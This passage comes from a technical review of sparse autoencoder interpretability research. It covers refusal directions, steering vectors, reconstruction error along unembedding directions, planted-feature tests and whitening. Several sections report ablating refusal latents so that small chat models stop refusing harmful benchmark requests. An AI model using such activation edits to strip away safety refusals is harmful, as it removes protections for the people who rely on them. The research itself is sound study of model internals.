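Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, ran both tests on the refusal direction of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a 24-layer model. They trained two SAEs on its middle-layer activations, each with 32,768 latents and trained on 400 million tokens. One used text from the Pile, which they describe as web text, and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of chatbot conversations. They kept the training settings identical and put the Pile text into the model's chat format too.

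On standard measures, each SAE did better on the kind of text it was trained on:

| Training text | Test text | Active latents | Variance explained | Rise in cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 0.39 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 0.50 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 0.62 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 0.28 |

Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction from the last token of 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. The chat SAE reconstructed this difference of means with a clearly higher cosine similarity to the original and a lower relative error, even though it used fewer active latents on chat text.

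The gap was larger for sparse approximation. They ranked latents by the size of $\Delta_i$, kept the top $k$, and fitted new coefficients to the original direction by linear regression. The web SAE needed more than 32 latents to approximate the direction better than a single chat SAE latent did. This ranking may not find the best $k$ latents, so the web SAE's dictionary could allow a sparser approximation than these results suggest.

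The top latents also differed in meaning between the two SAEs. In the chat SAE, the top two fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model's refusal, and the third fired at the end of harmless requests and had a negative coefficient. In the web SAE, the top latent often fired at the end of the assistant's reply, and the second fired on newlines, often in text about chemistry. Only the third, which fired at the end of harmless instructions, was obviously related to the task. Kissane and colleagues warn that they looked only briefly at each latent.

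For the steering test, they found the latent in each SAE most aligned with the refusal direction and removed its decoder direction from the activations at every layer and token. They then tested the model on 100 harmful instructions from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Removing the chat SAE's latent direction prevented more refusals than removing the web SAE's, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. Apart from a quick check that the model still wrote sensible text, they measured only refusals. A model this small often gives poor answers to harmful requests even when it doesn't refuse.

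The web latent responded to words like "bomb" and "terrorists" anywhere in a request, so it probably represents harmful subject matter in general. Kissane and colleagues think that harmful instructions are too rare in web text for the SAE to dedicate a latent to them. The earlier sparsity calculation predicts the same for rare features.

Two variants suggest that the training text was responsible. An SAE trained only on the instructions from the chat data, about 100 million tokens, still beat the web SAE on this test and many of the others. Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on activations from the base model, the version before chat training. The one trained on chat text rebuilt the chat model's refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on web text, so the text mattered more than which version of the model supplied the activations.

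Kissane and colleagues call the post an interim report with preliminary results. They studied one small model with one SAE design and trained a single SAE for each condition, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary across random seeds.

### Image classes

In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) applied sparse approximation to LLaVA-NeXT 7B, a language model that also accepts images. They made steering vectors by averaging activations over the image tokens for one class of photographs and subtracting the average for another class. Adding such a vector changes how the model describes an image. When they steered the model toward "pizza" on a picture of hay bales on a farm, it described a picnic.

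The SAEs had about 32,000 latents, with five active on average, and were trained on images with captions. Gradient descent chose the latents and coefficients together, with a reward for high cosine similarity to the target vector and a penalty for each latent used. Fewer than 100 latents approximated the steering vectors well. Random vectors, a control needed because the dictionary is large, were much harder to approximate, and individual neurons made a worse dictionary than latents. When a language model graded the outputs, about 20 latents steered the model roughly as well as the original vector. Latents with positive coefficients fired on images of the target class, and those with negative coefficients fired on images of the original class.

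These good approximations came from SAEs with serious reconstruction problems. Replacing the model's activations with SAE reconstructions at the image tokens reduced accuracy on visual question answering only slightly, but doing so at every token reduced it to near chance. Rajaram and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the difference between captions and multiple-choice questions. A decoder can therefore contain a concept vector even when the SAE's reconstructions are a poor substitute for the model's activations.

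### Refusal in larger and newer models

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, studied 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of requests with missing information and of tasks the model can't do. The difference-of-means vectors for the different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. Using SAEs on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers looked for latents that fire more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They kept the top-ranked latents and added up their decoder directions, weighted by how strongly each latent fired on a given prompt. The average cosine between this sum and the original vector was between 0.85 and 0.97 for each kind of refusal.

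This is much better than the web SAE did on the small Qwen model. One possible reason is that Joad and colleagues' Gemma SAEs were trained on the instruction-tuned model. But the model, SAE design and latent selection method also differed, so the result doesn't isolate the cause.

They also steered with the average decoder direction of ten refusal latents. At the strengths they report, Gemma refused 71–100% of harmful prompts and 65–100% of harmless ones. Steering with the original vectors gave a similar pattern for all 11 kinds of refusal, although the vectors were far from parallel. Inducing refusal is weak evidence that an SAE has rebuilt a particular vector, since many different vectors can do it.

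Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, found an even larger mismatch between a direction's similarity to the probe direction and its effect on the model. The task was to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse a question it couldn't answer or make up an answer. The difference of class means was 63 degrees from the probe direction. One latent in a Qwen-Scope SAE had a cosine of only 0.16 to 0.25 with two versions of the probe direction. Yet adding its decoder direction made all 30 test answers begin with typical refusal words, such as "As", at about half the strength that the probe direction needed. Only about a third of these answers were actual refusals, and forcing the model to start with the same words had the same effect.

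This SAE was trained on the base model and explained only half the variance of the activations in the test. It still had a latent for the opening words of a refusal, and other latents responded to apologies, hedging and official-sounding language. Kazei ran a causal test only on the opening-word latent.

A latent's high cosine with a concept direction doesn't guarantee that changing the latent affects the model's behavior either. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) selected latents by their cosine with the refusal direction and reversed the latents' strengths to see if the model would comply with harmful requests. This worked on Llama 3.1 8B but not on Gemma 2 2B. It worked on both when they took the highest-cosine latents at each layer and kept only those with the largest estimated effect on the model's first output token.

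### Missing or spread out

A sparse approximation may be poor because the dictionary lacks the concept or because it spreads the concept over many latents. The reconstructed difference of means $\hat r$ helps to tell these cases apart, since it should still match $r$ closely if the concept is only spread out, but not if the SAE has lost it.

Kissane and colleagues' web SAE lost more of the refusal direction than the chat SAE, and it needed dozens of latents to approximate what one chat latent could, so spreading can't be the whole explanation. The loss could be in the encoder or the decoder. Fitting coefficients to the whole dictionary, without the ranking by $\Delta_i$, would help to show which.

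A third explanation is that the vector itself combines several concepts. Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in subject matter as well as in whether the model refuses them. Yeo and colleagues found separate latents for harm and refusal, and suppressing the harm latents also weakened the refusal latents. If so, an SAE that uses several latents for the refusal direction represents it correctly.

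In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by pairing each activation from one class with its nearest neighbor in the other, subtracting, and training an SAE with 16 latents on the differences. Training on differences avoids the mismatch Mayne and colleagues found, because the SAE learns from the same kind of vector it has to decompose. On Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, a vector for "unsafe" answers contained directions for rejecting requests.

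At a middle layer of Qwen, removing one of those rejection directions from the unsafe vector before steering raised the score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of how much a model helps with forbidden requests, from 0.057 to 0.352. At the middle layer of Llama, the score rose from 0.014 to 0.084. At the later layers, the change was small or close to zero. The rejection directions were therefore part of the difference of means and partly cancelled its intended effect, at least in the middle layers.

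For the refusal direction in the small Qwen model, missing latents are still the better explanation for most of the gap between the two SAEs. Both SAEs had to rebuild the same vector, so the fact that it is a mixture can't explain why one did so much better. If the web SAE had too few latents to include one for refusal, a wider SAE trained on the same text should recover the direction. Kissane and colleagues suggest testing this with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which have up to a million latents.

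## Error along unembedding directions and its effect on the next token

Simple arithmetic converts an SAE's last-layer error along unembedding directions into a change in the model's predictions. At earlier layers, this requires a gradient or an experiment. By contrast, finding out whether a model uses a probe direction or a steering vector requires an experiment.

### From error to odds

Leave aside the final normalisation for now. The logit of token $t$ is then $u_t \cdot x$, where $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. A splice replaces $x$ with $\hat{x} = x - e$, which changes the logit by $-u_t \cdot e$. The gap between the logits of tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by

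$$-(u_a - u_b)\cdot e$$

The odds of $a$ over $b$ are the exponential of the gap between their logits. Suppose the difference between the unembedding rows for "Paris" and "Rome" has length 1.5, and the reconstruction falls 0.4 short along that direction. The gap shrinks by 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, which divides the odds by $\exp(0.6)$, or about 1.8. If "Paris" was ten times as likely as "Rome", it is now about 5.5 times as likely.

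The same arithmetic turns a directional FVU into a typical error in the gap. If $v$ is the direction of $u_a - u_b$, the root mean square error is

$$\lVert u_a - u_b \rVert \sqrt{\text{FVU}_v \cdot \text{Var}(v \cdot x)}$$

For a difference vector of length 1.5, this gives:

| Standard deviation of activations along $v$ | Directional FVU | Typical error in the gap | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
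| 2 | 10% | 0.95 | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 1% | 0.30 | 1.35 times |
| 0.05 | 100% | 0.075 | 1.08 times |

In the last row, the SAE reconstructs none of the variation along the direction, so a probe that depended on it would be useless. The model's choice between the two tokens still hardly changes, because activations vary too little along this direction to affect it much. FVU measures error relative to a direction's variance, but the change in the logits depends on the absolute error.

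The effect on the whole prediction also depends on which tokens the model considers likely. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the original and the new probabilities, weighted by the original ones. For small errors it is approximately

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{Var}_{t \sim p}(u_t \cdot e)$$

where the variance is over tokens drawn from the model's original prediction $p$. If the model gives two tokens a probability of 50% each, a shift of 0.6 in their gap causes a KL divergence of 0.044. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, the same shift causes about 0.002. There is therefore no fixed list of output directions that an SAE has to preserve, since the important ones change from token to token.

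### Singular directions of the unembedding matrix

The rows of the unembedding matrix overlap, so the error along them doesn't add up to a total. The matrix's singular value decomposition supplies directions that do. It gives one perpendicular direction $v_j$ for each dimension of the activation, and a gain $\sigma_j$ for each direction. An error component of size $c$ along $v_j$ changes the list of all logits by a vector of length $\sigma_j |c|$, so the squared logit error is

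$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,(v_j \cdot e)^2$$

Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, study how these gains affect SAEs. They first subtract the average logit. If two directions have gains of 100 and 1, an error along the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared logit error as an equal error along the second.

An SAE's logit error is therefore another weighted average of directional FVUs. The weight of direction $j$ is its share of the logit variance, which is proportional to $\sigma_j^2$ times the activation variance along $v_j$. Suppose activations vary along only two singular directions. The first has 5% of the variance and a gain of 10, and the second has 95% and a gain of 1. The first then accounts for 84% of the logit variance. An SAE with a directional FVU of 40% along the first and 1% along the second has a total FVU of 3%, but it leaves 34% of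 the logit variance unexplained.

Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on the same information in two forms, one with the unembedding matrix's gains left in and one with them removed. On three language models, the SAEs trained without gains reconstructed the gain-free activations better in all 18 settings, but the SAEs trained with gains reconstructed the logits better in 17 of them. An ordinary SAE at the last layer is like the SAEs trained without gains, because its input is just a rotation of the gain-free form when the unembedding matrix maps no direction to zero. Its training penalizes errors of the same size equally, regardless of their effect on the next token.

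Weighting errors by their effect on the logits doesn't always produce better latents. In Xiao and Wilson's artificial data, the SAE recovered the true features best when its input had the same scaling as the space that generated them. When the features came from the gain-free space, SAEs trained without gains scored 0.84 and those trained on logits scored 0.50, where 1 is a perfect match. When the features came from logit space, the scores were 0.48 without gains and 0.84 on logits.

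### Directions that the unembedding almost ignores

None of the three full-vocabulary matrices in that study has an exact null space, so every direction affects some logits at least slightly. But a direction with a very small gain can still hold a lot of activation variance, and error along it then raises the total FVU while barely changing $u_t \cdot e$ for any token.

Such an error can still change predictions through the final normalisation, which divides the activation by its root mean square entry $r(x)$ before the unembedding. (GPT-2's version also subtracts the mean entry first.) With normalisation, the gap after the splice is

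$$\text{gap}' = \frac{r(x)}{r(\hat{x})}\left(\text{gap} - \frac{(u_a - u_b)\cdot e}{r(x)}\right)$$

The error now shifts each gap by a different amount and multiplies all gaps by the same factor. Suppose an activation has length 100, with a component of 60 along an ignored direction and 80 along the rest. If an SAE sets the ignored component to zero and copies the rest, the length falls to 80 and every gap grows by a quarter. A gap of 4 becomes 5, and the odds rise from 55 to 148. The model becomes more confident, although the error has no component along any unembedding row. An error that lengthens the activation along the ignored direction flattens the prediction.

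Normalisation can also hide an error. If an SAE shrinks the whole activation by 10%, normalisation cancels the shrinkage and the predictions stay the same.

Gemma-2-2B also applies a smooth cap to its logits, so *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) treats the products of decoder directions with the unembedding matrix as values before the cap and doesn't compare their absolute size across model families.

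### Evidence close to a direct measurement

Nobody appears to have published an SAE's directional FVU along the unembedding directions of individual tokens, though the calculation takes little compute. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) uses a shortcut to compare the effects of removing latents, and the same shortcut would work for error vectors. The squared logit error equals $e^\top G e$, where $G$ is the unembedding matrix's transpose multiplied by the matrix itself. For GPT-2, $G$ is 768 × 768, so the shortcut avoids computing 50,257 logits per token.

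*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows that logit accuracy can improve without a change in explained variance. It trains a dictionary on the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of on activations, with an added loss for the error in the top-ranked token's logit. In a pilot on Qwen3.5-9B, raising the weight of this loss late in training lowered the error on selected logits but left the explained variance of the rows unchanged.

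Vectors of equal length can have very different effects on a token's logit, depending on their direction. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. They called a latent semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's embeddings, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. They removed 100 semantic latents per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the logit of each latent's top token. The median change ranged from 0.8 to 7.1 across layers. For other latents of matched norm that were active at the same position, it ranged from 0.02 to 0.13.

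These figures describe the effects of latents, not the SAE's reconstruction error, but they show that two changes of the same size to an activation can differ more than tenfold in their effect on a logit. In Llama, almost no latents in the first layers pass the test for output tokens, but more than half do at the last layer. Much of the dictionary of an SAE near the output therefore consists of directions that promote particular tokens.

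### Errors before the last layer

At a middle layer, later layers transform the error before it reaches the logits. The closest equivalent of an unembedding direction is then a gradient. For any output quantity $J$, such as a token's log probability or the gap between two logits,

$$J(x - e) \approx J(x) - \nabla J(x) \cdot e$$

The gradient plays the role of $u_a - u_b$, but it varies with the token and the text. The approximation holds only for small errors, and SAE errors can be large. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, they amounted to 12% to 33% of the variance outside PC1. An error at one token also affects predictions at later tokens through attention, and the gradient of a single prediction doesn't include those effects.

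A splice test avoids both problems, but it can't separate the effects of error along different directions. Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, trained an ordinary TopK SAE at each of the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Replacing a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised cross-entropy by 0.07 to 0.13 nats at layers 0 to 10, 0.18 at layers 13 and 14, and 0.39 at layer 15, the last layer. Later layers may dampen errors introduced earlier, or the last layer's activations may be harder to reconstruct.

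### Random errors of the same length

Comparing an SAE's error with a random error of the same length is one way to test whether the SAE's error lies along sensitive directions. In GPT-2 small, replacing a residual-stream activation with its SAE reconstruction caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as high as replacing it with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. The test covered two million tokens, and the gap appeared at every layer. The ratio was lower, from 0.9 to 1.7, for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers.

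Several simple explanations fail:

- Shrinkage of the reconstructions doesn't account for the gap.
- A few extreme tokens don't either, because the whole distribution of KL values was higher for the SAE.
- SAE errors at neighboring tokens might reinforce each other, while random errors cancel. But with a splice at only one token, the SAE's KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as high.

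The excess varied a lot from token to token. On many tokens, the SAE's KL divergence was typical of the values for 500 random vectors at the same distance, but on many others it was far higher. Tokens with a large excess at one layer tended to have a large excess at other layers too, but they had nothing obvious in common.

For small errors, KL divergence grows with the square of the error's size, so a ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 means the error is about 1.5 to 2.1 times as large along the directions the model is sensitive to. This excess is modest in a 768-dimensional space, where a random error's component along any one direction is typically about 1/28 of its length.

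Random vectors are also a weak baseline. They spread equally over all dimensions, including many along which activations barely vary, while an SAE's error presumably lies mostly where activations do vary. The model might respond more strongly to any error there. However, in Salfati's noise test, GPT-2 was about equally sensitive along every principal component, which counts against this explanation. If that is right, the excess effect of SAE errors has to come from errors that align with directions that matter for a particular token. Testing random errors with the same covariance as the SAE's errors would help to separate the two explanations.

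The result also depends on how random vectors are matched to reconstructions. A partial replication, on the attention and feed-forward outputs of the first two layers, matched them by cosine similarity instead of distance. It got a different result for GPT-2's first attention layer, where the random vectors produced a very high KL divergence. The replicator suggested that SAEs might do better than random changes when the cosine similarity is low but worse when it is high, which is the case people care about more.

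### Splitting the error along a prediction direction

Zeng and colleagues split the error into a part parallel to a "prediction direction" and a part perpendicular to it. They define the prediction direction for a token as the gradient of the log probability of the actual next token with respect to the activation.

For each token, ScopeSAE selects the layer between 3 and 11 where the dot product of the activation and the gradient is largest. It trains a single TopK SAE with 64 active latents on the selected activations from all tokens. In the splice test, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation only at each token's selected layer. This lowered cross-entropy by about 0.20 nats compared with the unmodified model, while an ordinary TopK SAE raised it by 0.10.

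Zeng and colleagues then added each part of the error back to the reconstruction:

| Activation after the splice | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 3.778 |
| Reconstruction plus parallel error | 3.667 |
| Reconstruction plus perpendicular error | 4.108 |

Only about 1% of the error's length lay along the prediction direction, compared with 1.8% for a random vector in this model's 2,048 dimensions. Restoring this part would barely change total FVU, but it changed cross-entropy by 0.111, a third as much as restoring all the rest of the error.

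The perpendicular part is harder to interpret because, by definition, it has no first-order effect on the log probability of the next token. The 0.33 increase in cross-entropy must therefore come from the size of the change or from its effect on later tokens. Adding the logit gradients of the model's three most probable tokens to the parallel part made little difference. The parallel part then lowered cross-entropy by 0.128, and the remainder raised it by 0.351, so a few gradients don't capture most of the error's effect.

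Zeng and colleagues conclude that ScopeSAE improves predictions by discarding material unrelated to the prediction. They also report that the reconstruction's component along the prediction direction was typically 1.28 times as long as the original's, which they interpret as selective preservation. But restoring the original component improved predictions, which shouldn't happen if the SAE had strengthened the component's support for the right answer. The ratio ignores sign and becomes large whenever the original component is close to zero, so the splice results are better evidence.

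An improvement also moves the predictions away from those of the model that the SAE is supposed to describe. ScopeSAE's KL divergence from the original predictions was 495, compared with 109 for the ordinary TopK SAE. These appear to be sums over passages of 512 tokens, which would make them about 1.0 and 0.2 nats per token. When Zeng and colleagues finetuned the decoder to match the original predictions, KL divergence fell to 98 and the improvement disappeared.

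### Does the choice of layer leak the answer?

ScopeSAE uses the true next token to choose a layer, which could leak information that the model doesn't have. The model computes the activation from earlier tokens, so the activation can't contain the answer. But the rule picks the layer where the activation contributes most to the true token, so a reconstruction that strengthened this contribution would help most at that layer.

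Zeng and colleagues tested this by retraining with the model's own top guess in place of the true next token. They also separated the tokens on which the guess was right from those on which it was wrong. The table gives the change in cross-entropy:

| Token used to choose the layer | All tokens | Guess right | Guess wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True next token | −0.197 | −0.438 | +0.144 |
| Model's top guess | −0.206 | −0.469 | +0.167 |

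The improvement doesn't depend on the true token. The split by correctness is even stronger evidence, because a leak of the true token should help most where the model's own guess is wrong, and predictions got worse there. ScopeSAE seems to make the model more confident in its existing guess, which lowers average cross-entropy if the guess is right often enough. Applying the same layer-choice rule to ordinary SAEs, one per layer, raised cross-entropy by 0.081, so the choice of layer alone doesn't explain the improvement.

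This control covers the choice of layer, but the parallel and perpendicular parts still depend on the gradient for the true next token. The value of 0.111 might differ for a direction based on the model's prediction instead.

The reported accuracy and cross-entropy are also hard to reconcile. The averages in the table imply that the top guess was right on about 59% of tokens, but the unmodified model's cross-entropy works out at nearly 4.0 nats. Both can be true only if the model's loss averaged about 9 nats on the other tokens, so the two results may come from different text samples. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, ScopeSAE lowered cross-entropy by 1.15 nats, which is surprisingly large because the model was initially trained to minimise this loss. All four models are chat models, and their later training may have made them worse at predicting web text.

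### Reconstruction error and the joint effect of latents

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, compare total reconstruction error with another measure of fidelity, how well the sum of latents' individual effects predicts the effect of removing several at once. They take the 16 most active latents on a prompt, remove random subsets of them from the activation, and record an output such as the logit gap between the right and wrong form of a verb. If the rest of the model were linear, the prediction would be exact.

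The linear approximation is often close. At one later layer in each of three models, it typically left between 1.5% and 8% of the variance in the output unexplained. The fit was usually worse at early layers. When GPT-2 small had to repeat a name, the unexplained share was 30% at layer 4 and 1.3% at layer 10. This supports using linear approximations near the output and distrusting them far from it, though in one of nine such comparisons, in Llama-3.1-8B, the fit was better at the earlier layer.

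Ma and colleagues also compared six SAEs for layer 17 of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. They measured two kinds of mistake that the sum of individual effects makes on new subsets. "Sign error" is how often it gets the direction of the change wrong. "Selection regret" is how much worse the subset it ranks first is than the best one. The table shows the rank correlation of each with FVU on the prompt, and with the share of variance that the sum leaves unexplained:

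| Task | FVU and sign error | FVU and regret | Unexplained share and sign error | Unexplained share and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a name | −0.08 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Identifying the indirect object | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

FVU barely predicts these mistakes. The unexplained share predicts them better, but part of that advantage is automatic because the share is computed from the same predictions on the same subsets.

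However, this doesn't test how reconstruction error affects the next token, because Ma and colleagues leave the error vector in the activation throughout. Zeng and colleagues' splice tests remove the error vector, and in those tests total error was a fairly good guide to the change in next-token predictions. The ordinary TopK SAE had a normalised squared error of 0.13 and a KL divergence of 109, while two older designs had an error of 0.36 and a KL divergence of about 650. The five SAEs with both figures ranked in the same order on each, except that one adjacent pair was swapped.

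## Experiments that change the data or the training objective

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so it is hard to explain why an SAE misses a direction. Researchers therefore either build artificial activations from features they choose and check which ones the SAE finds, or change how heavily the training loss weights error along each direction and see what the SAE keeps.

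### Planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random unit vectors $f_i$ in a 100-dimensional space and treated them as the true features. Each artificial activation is a sum of the features that happen to be active:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

The switch $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and the strength $c_i$ is usually close to 1. Features switch on independently, and about 20 are active at once. In one version, every feature has the same probability, 0.625%. In the other, probabilities are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from about 6% down to one in 300,000, because latents in real SAEs differ widely in how often they fire.

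The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a budget of 20 active latents, which matches the ground truth. The four designs were TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK (which applies the limit to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others) and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size).

When all features were equally frequent, the three SAE designs other than TopK explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any decoder direction of the BatchTopK SAE. The TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. When frequencies were unequal, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's advantage to its hard limit on the number of active latents for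 every token, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Explaining two thirds of the variance is easy here. By a rough calculation, a greedy search could explain about 90% of the variance with 20 directions picked from 3,200 random ones. A low total error is therefore not enough to identify the true dictionary.

A missing feature also does not imply an unusually large error along its direction. With equal frequencies, the variance is spread almost evenly over the 100 dimensions, so directional FVU averaged over the 3,200 true directions must be close to the total FVU of 33%, whether or not the dictionary contains them. Directional FVU is also a poor measure of how well any one feature is reconstructed in these data, because only about 3% of the variance along a feature's direction comes from that feature and the rest comes from overlapping features. Since synthetic data have perfect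 labels, a probe for each planted feature, applied to the reconstructions, would measure the loss of that feature much better.

### Why the rare features go missing

According to the earlier sparsity argument, an SAE misses rare features when it has too few latents. The SAEs in these experiments had one latent for every feature and still missed the rare ones. The most frequent quarter of the features accounts for about 92% of all activity, and the rarest quarter for about 0.05%. An SAE can probably reduce its error more by giving a frequent feature a second latent than by giving a rare feature its first.

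But rare features explain little of the remaining error. If the 43% of features that TopK recovered are the most frequent ones, they supply nearly 99% of the activity, yet the SAE explains only 71% of the variance. In that case, most of its error must come from features whose directions are in the decoder but whose strengths the encoder gets wrong.

These data differ from real activations in ways that limit the conclusion. All the features are about equally strong when they fire, so the experiment tests rarity but not faintness. The features also fire independently, whereas real concepts occur together. Korznikov and colleagues argue that a more realistic setting would only be harder, but their data have unusually many active features for the number of dimensions. The other active features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.5 along any feature's direction, against a signal of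 about 1. At that noise level, an encoder that already had the true directions would, by a rough calculation, pick only about a third of the active features correctly. With 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the noise would be about half as large.

The artificial activations also don't come from a language model, so the experiment can't show whether a missed feature would have mattered. And if real activations aren't sums of independent directions, as the artificial ones are, the recovery rates may not carry over to them.

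Korznikov and colleagues therefore ran a second test on real activations, in which they restricted how far SAE decoder directions could move during training. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an unrestricted JumpReLU SAE with 73,728 latents, 160 of them active, explained 85% of the variance. An SAE whose decoder directions were frozen at random values explained 58%. A third, whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, explained 79%. This last restriction is fairly loose, because up to 36% of a direction's squared length can still come from training.

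In a BatchTopK SAE with random decoder directions, the best single latent detected concepts with 70% accuracy, the same as in a fully trained SAE. The encoder was still trained, and this test depends on it. So if a dictionary lacks a concept's direction, that is weak evidence that the reconstruction has lost the concept.

### Latents that never start

Simon and colleagues used artificial data to isolate a cause that has nothing to do with rarity or faintness. Before a latent's threshold applies, its score is the dot product of its encoder weights $w$ with the activation, which splits into a constant and a part that depends on the token:

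$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation. If the mean is long compared with the variation around it, the constant decides everything. Latents that point away from the mean never fire, and latents that point toward it fire on every token. Simon and colleagues measure the problem by $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each entry of the activation. For a random encoder tested on 100,000 tokens, they derive the share of latents with permanently negative scores as

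$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

with $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. The share is almost zero at $\gamma = 1$, about 30% at 8 and about 46% at 40. A TopK SAE loses more, because the latents most aligned with the mean win every slot.

The decoder's constant vector can learn the mean during training, but only slowly. At $\gamma$ of 30 or more, it had captured only 50–70% of the mean after two million steps. In artificial data with $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.38. Starting the constant vector at the centre of the data raised this to 0.97 and cut the reconstruction error about tenfold. Every true feature was equally frequent, so the directions the ordinary SAE had lost were worth keeping.

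This matters less for most language models. GPT-2 and the Pythia models have a low $\gamma$, and centring barely changed their SAEs. But the choice of centre can matter where a few tokens have extreme activations. At one layer of ModernBERT, a bidirectional language model, 55% of latents were dead at the start of training. Subtracting the mean raised this to 89%, because a few extreme tokens had pulled the mean away from typical activations. Subtracting the geometric median, which is less sensitive to outliers, left no dead latents.

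### Whitening

Whitening removes the differences in variance altogether. It subtracts the mean, takes the component along each principal component $u_i$, and divides by that component's standard deviation:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \frac{u_i \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_i + \varepsilon}}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by numbers close to zero. Every whitened component has a variance of about 1. If the training loss is the squared error of the whitened components, it equals

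$$\sum_i \frac{\mathbb{E}[(u_i \cdot e)^2]}{\lambda_i} = \sum_i \text{FVU}_i$$

which is the plain sum of the directional FVUs, without the variance shares that weight them in the total FVU. In GPT-2, PC1's weight falls from about 97% to 0.13%, and the weight of the last 512 components rises from roughly 0.1% to two thirds.

In the four-component example from the discussion of reverse water-filling, the ideal code for ordinary squared error used 6.5 bits, had a total FVU of 1.4%, and lost the faintest component completely. With a whitened loss and the same number of bits, the ideal code divides the bits equally among the components and has a directional FVU of 10.6% along all four. That is an improvement from 100% for the faintest component, but the largest worsens from 0.5%, and total FVU also rises to 10.6%.

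This loss suits people who use linear probes. In the original space, activations can have any variance along a probe's direction, but after whitening they have a variance of 1 along every direction. The loss therefore no longer favours a probe that happens to lie along PC1 over a probe for truth.

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening for five models of images, proteins and genomes, where centring alone leaves 21–73% of latents dead at the worst layer before training. But they warn that whitening forces the SAE to use capacity representing originally low-variance directions as faithfully as high-variance ones, although the high-variance ones may contain more of the structure worth finding. They also describe partial whitening, which changes each variance $\lambda$ to $\lambda^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha = 0$ leaves the data unchanged and $\alpha = 1$ is full whitening. At $\alpha = 0.6$,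 a component that had 1,000 times the variance of another has about 16 times as much. This setting removed all dead latents from their worst case, a genome model, but they used the intermediate settings only to count dead latents before training. Delisle and Tan's PC1 bypass is much narrower, since it takes only one direction out of competition.

### What whitening did on SAEBench

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained matched SAEs with and without whitening on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They scored them on SAEBench. The table gives averages over all settings:

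| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss recovered in the splice test | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Accuracy of a probe on one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing a confounding concept | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Removing one concept without harming others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

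The ReLU SAEs use the older $L_1$ penalty. The last two rows are SAEBench's disentanglement scores. The first measures whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on something irrelevant, such as gender in a classifier for professions. The second measures whether removing the latents for one class hurts only that class's probe.

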